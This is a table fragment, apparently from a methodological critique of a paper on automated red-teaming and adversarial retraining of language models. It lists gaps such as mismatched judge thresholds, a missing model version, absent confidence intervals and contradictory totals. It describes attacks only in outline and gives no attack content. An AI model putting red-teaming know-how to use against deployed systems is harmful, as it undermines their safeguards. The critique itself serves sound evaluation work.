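| How attacks were selected and labelled, and how many labels people checked | The paper gives two different cut-offs for the judge's score |
| The attack budget and the exact version of every model | The team generated 500 prompts per run, but the version of GPT-4o is missing |
| The number of complete runs and of repeated trainings, with confidence intervals | One low score supports the claim about training cycles |
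| The result of retraining on the same amount of ordinary data | The adversarial samples' share of the gain is unknown |
| Every saved version's results on every round's attacks | The paper has no results for the retrained versions on the loop's attacks |
| The success of new attacks aimed at the final version | None appear, so the durability claim is untested |
| Totals that agree with the category figures | Two pairs of settings have identical rows and different totals |
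| Who ran the evaluation, and what they withheld | The developers tested their own method; they sensibly withheld the instructions for generating attacks |
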